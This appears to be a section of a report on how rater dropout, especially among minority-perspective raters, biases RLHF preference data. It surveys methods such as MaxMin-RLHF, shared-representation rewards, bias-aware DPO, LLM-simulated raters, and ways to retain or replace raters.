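In his 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about why some cults become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. He suggests that the doubters may leave first, so the average member becomes more committed even if nobody's mind changes. The usual explanation is instead that members who have given up everything for a belief can't admit they were wrong. The title refers to cooling a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape. Yudkowsky also warns that after a group expels its outliers, its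 position shifts and "someone else will become the oddball", much as a rater's agreement score falls when like-minded colleagues leave.

His evidence is a handful of anecdotes, including one about a mailing list that moved to the left after a few members insulted its libertarians. Most of the libertarians quit, and most of the others stopped posting. It is also unclear from the argument which members of a minority stay. Some of the red teamers who tested for stereotypes about their own group felt they were protecting others like them. If people with that motive stay longest, the remaining minority will be more distinctive than the original one, and weighting will overcorrect.

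A company can check in which direction dropout skewed its ratings by using a refreshment sample, which survey researchers draw at random after people have dropped out. A vendor could recruit new raters from the same population and give them the same items as the remaining raters. If the new minority raters' preferences differ from those of the minority raters who stayed, the difference estimates the bias that weighting would miss. This works only if the new raters don't have to pass the filter that removed their predecessors.

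Past labels can also help. *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025) notes that estimates can remain unbiased if dropout depends on people's earlier answers but not on the answer they would have given next. Dropout caused by an agreement filter meets this condition, because the filter scores raters on labels the vendor already has. The vendor could give extra weight to firm dissenters who narrowly passed the filter by luck. If none passed, the vendor has no one to reweight, and the records can only show what was lost.

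### Training a model for divided preferences

Instead of changing the weights, developers can change what the training tries to achieve. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the language model to serve the worst-off group. Unlike the distributionally robust method described earlier, theirs first works out which raters belong together:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts their choices.
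2. Retrain each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeat until the assignments settle.
3. Adjust the language model step by step, each time raising the reward of the group that currently has the lowest.

The resulting model π should maximize

(lowest average reward among the groups) − λ × (distance of π from the starting model),

where λ is again the strength of the penalty.

Chakraborty and colleagues show why a single reward model fails. They had GPT-4 play raters with two opposed sets of preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices. When that group was outnumbered two to one, accuracy on its choices fell to 49%, and at ten to one it was 42%, worse than guessing. Accuracy for the other group rose from 67% to about 72%.

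In one test, the MaxMin model beat the starting model in 60% of comparisons judged by the second group's preferences. A model trained on a single reward beat the starting model in 52% when the two groups were equal in size and 45% when the ratio was ten to one. But the MaxMin model seems to have been trained on equal groups, so only the 52% is a fair comparison. A smaller experiment did include a 20% minority, which preferred short film reviews while the majority preferred positive ones. The MaxMin method satisfied both groups.

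*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% to come close to serving both groups equally, because it learns each group's reward from that group's labels alone. The error in that reward shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so reducing the minority share from 20% to 5% roughly doubles the error.

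Their alternative assumes that groups value the same underlying qualities in different proportions. A group's reward parameters are

θ = B × w,

where B describes the shared qualities and w is a short list of weights for that group. Everyone's labels help to estimate B, so the minority's labels mainly have to determine w. The table shows how well each method served the minority. Training on the minority's true preferences would have scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on math problems.

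| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Learning shared values helps most when the minority is very small. On math problems, MaxMin did better once the minority's share reached 15%. But the simulated groups shared some values. In the review task, the minority gave 30% of its weight to the brevity that the majority wanted. A minority with less in common would gain less. The labels also came from formulas, so a 1% minority's labels were as typical of the group as a 20% minority's. After real attrition, the remaining raters' labels may be less typical.

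Other recent methods try to get more from a few minority labels. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a reward model on everyone's data, then continues training it on the minority's data, which requires group labels. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) keeps only the minority choices that a general reward model gets wrong, about a third to a half of them. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) scores each answer against the standards of its own preference group. All three methods need some minority labels to start with. *MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable to train and computationally demanding, since it needs several reward models.

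### What the data must record

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, object to the MaxMin rule of raising whichever group's reward is lowest, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward between answers. If every answer were worth 10 points more to one group, its members would make the same choices, but another group might then count as worst off under MaxMin. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this problem. They favor the plain average, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the reward functions so that groups become comparable, but this is a modeling choice and doesn't show who is really worse off.

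Learning the average is also hard. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous labels aren't enough to learn it, even with unlimited data. If the company can link pairs of labels to the same rater, it can estimate how much raters differ and partly correct for the differences. The paper also gives a method that trains directly on raters' choices and is guaranteed to reach the right model. This method uses data in which every type of rater has labeled every item, and it learns only from the items on which all types agree.

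Suppose three equally large types of rater choose A 80%, 80% and 10% of the time, and one rater from each type labels every item. All three choose A on 6.4% of items and B on 3.6%. The logarithm of 6.4 / 3.6 is 0.58, which equals the sum of the three types' reward gaps (1.39 + 1.39 − 2.20). The unanimous items are therefore enough to recover the average gap, but the other 90% of items go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no training loss of this kind can use the disagreements and still guarantee recovering the average.

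Attrition is a serious problem for this method. Once the third type of rater has left, no item has a full set of labels. The other two types agree on 68% of items, so if the company carries on with them, it has far more usable data, but all of it comes from people who prefer A.

In their largest experiment, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Their method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the directly trained language model's from 67.4% to 71.7%. To build the training data, they repeatedly drew simulated choices for each item until all three types agreed. A real project can't keep asking raters the same question until they agree, so it would have to discard most of its disputed items.

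If nobody with the minority perspective remains, a company can still set a target itself. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) add to Direct Preference Optimization a number for each rater's bias towards a named attribute, such as length. They prove that one can infer from the labels how raters' biases differ, but not any bias they all share. If everyone left in the pool favors secular replies, nobody can tell from the labels whether those replies are better or the people who disagreed have left.

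The company has to choose how often the attribute should appear. Ferrara and colleagues planted biases, and their method removed 81–95% of the shift that ordinary training caused. With real raters, it removed about half of the extra length. The method could keep religious replies at their earlier frequency after every religious rater had left, but only if someone thought to name that attribute. It wouldn't show which religious replies those raters would have found helpful.

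### Can a model stand in for the people who left?

A language model can answer as if it were a member of the missing group. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate texts this way for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, then compared each model's spread of answers with that of real annotators from the group it was imitating.

When models trained to follow instructions were asked for a Black annotator's view, their ratings matched Black annotators' ratings less closely. Similarity fell most for offensiveness, by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to moving 30% of the model's answers one step further from the annotators' answers on a five-point scale. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings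 were close to the average, yet asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

Models without instruction training moved closer to every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that this training is the cause. Because the training often includes learning from raters' preferences, a simulated rater could have the same gap it is supposed to fill, though the study didn't test this.

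Similar accuracy across demographic groups can also hide the loss of a perspective. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 could predict the survey answers of 500 members of a Dutch panel. Accuracy was similar across gender, age and type of household. It was lowest for people with unusual answer patterns and for questions where answers varied widely, the cases in which a company would most need a substitute for a minority rater.

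Models also tend to portray a group as more uniform than it is. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) found this with four models and 3,200 human participants across 16 identities. One reason, according to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), is that people with the same demographic profile look identical to the model. The firm and mild dissenters in the earlier example might well have the same age, sex and nationality.

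Ten people simulated by one model do not provide ten independent opinions. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), four models labeled the same 825 utterances, and each model did so as one expert, as a second expert, and with no persona. Labels from the same model resembled each other more than labels from different models playing the same expert.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) proposes imitating a particular person from their old judgments. This seems more promising for attrition, because a vendor may still have labels from a rater who has left. It could at least distinguish a firm dissenter from a mild one, but the gains may be small. In Jia and colleagues' main test, Gemini matched 51.5% of a person's answers when given only background details and 53.6% when given a profile and relevant earlier answers. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% with no information about the person.

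Researchers can use a few human labels to find where simulated ratings go wrong. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) estimated how offensive different age groups found a set of comments. When they used GPT-5.2 alone, their confidence intervals contained the true group average between 12% and 53% of the time, depending on the prompt. When they corrected the model's ratings with human labels, the intervals contained it 95% of the time.

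One method spends more of the budget for human labels on groups for which the model makes larger errors. People aged 50 and over supplied about 26 labels instead of 22, and the error for that group fell slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Averaged over all age groups, though, spreading the labels evenly gave a smaller error (3.9 points compared with 6.0). The method estimates group averages and doesn't train a reward model. It also needs labels from people in the group, so a company should collect them before the last of those people leave.

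A company also needs a suitable test for its simulated raters. The standard *AltRA-Test* tends to fail a model that follows a small minority, so the paper recommends other versions for separate perspectives. With the standard version, the company could reject a good imitation of the missing raters because its ratings differ from those of everyone who stayed.

### Keeping and replacing raters

If agreement scores push people out, higher pay won't keep them. Instead of scoring agreement, the vendor can mix in test questions whose answers don't depend on perspective, such as which of two replies is in French. Suppose raters choose between two options and must get 16 of 20 questions right. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing, as does someone who always clicks the first option if the vendor shuffles the order. A careful dissenter passes as easily as anyone else, and other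 raters' departures don't affect the result. The pass mark should be lenient, since a strict one drove many workers away from Hata and colleagues' image task.

Higher pay is a better remedy when people leave for their own reasons. Doubling pay nearly halved dropout in one of Ritchey and colleagues' comparisons. The next table compares a raise, assumed to halve everyone's exit rate in the earlier pool of 100 raters, with ways of replacing those who leave.

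| Measure | Minority share after a year, constant exit rates | Minority share after a year, invented cascade rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 9.6% |
| A raise halves all exit rates | 16.3% | 15.6% |
| Replace all leavers; 20% of recruits are from the minority | 14.7% | 12.7% |
| Both of these | 16.8% | 16.2% |
| Replace each leaver with someone of the same perspective | 20% | 20% |

A general raise slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because minority raters still leave twice as fast as other raters. If they leave faster because more of them work through low-paying agencies, equal pay would address the cause. Better conditions may also improve the labels from raters who stay. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out, 100 raters whose judgments shift together provide less information than 100 independent ones.

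The minority share stays at 20% only if the company replaces each minority rater who leaves with another minority rater, which also prevents a cascade driven by isolation. To maintain a group of 20, the company would have to hire about 19 minority raters a year. It should hire quickly, since people who live through a drop in their group's share may remain likely to leave after the share recovers. It also has to select recruits for their perspective, not just their demographics, and hiring them won't help if an agreement filter removes them too.

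Citizens' assemblies, which bring together randomly chosen members of the public to discuss policy, face a similar problem. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) reports that dropout rates differed between groups across 25 assemblies in the US and Canada, so the panels no longer met the organizers' quotas. It proposes choosing standby members according to who is likely to drop out. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) aims to select a panel that stays representative without standbys.

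A red team could use the same idea and recruit more minority testers. With two who each have an 8% monthly chance of leaving, there is a 60% chance that at least one remains after a year. With five, the chance is 90%. But this calculation treats departures as independent, as the earlier work on assemblies did. If one departure makes others more likely, the chance with five testers is lower than 90%.

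A different approach is to ask many people for a little work each, which leaves hardly any time for attrition. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, aiming for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and politics. Each person rated only five responses, and attention checks screened for careless work. Agreement within each group was modest, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a few members can't represent the rest. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. This approach suits everyday judgments better than specialist rating or red teaming, which take time to learn.

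Neither a quota nor a raise removes the strain of distressing work. Group therapy helped at least one worker in the *AURA* interviews, but that is weak evidence that support keeps people in the job. A company can more easily keep each tester's workload from growing as others leave. In the earlier example, members of one group shared 12 hours a week of testing for abuse against that group. If the company caps each person at three hours, two remaining testers do six hours in total instead of 12. The company loses some coverage because the other six hours go undone until it hires someone, but the two remaining testers have less reason to leave.
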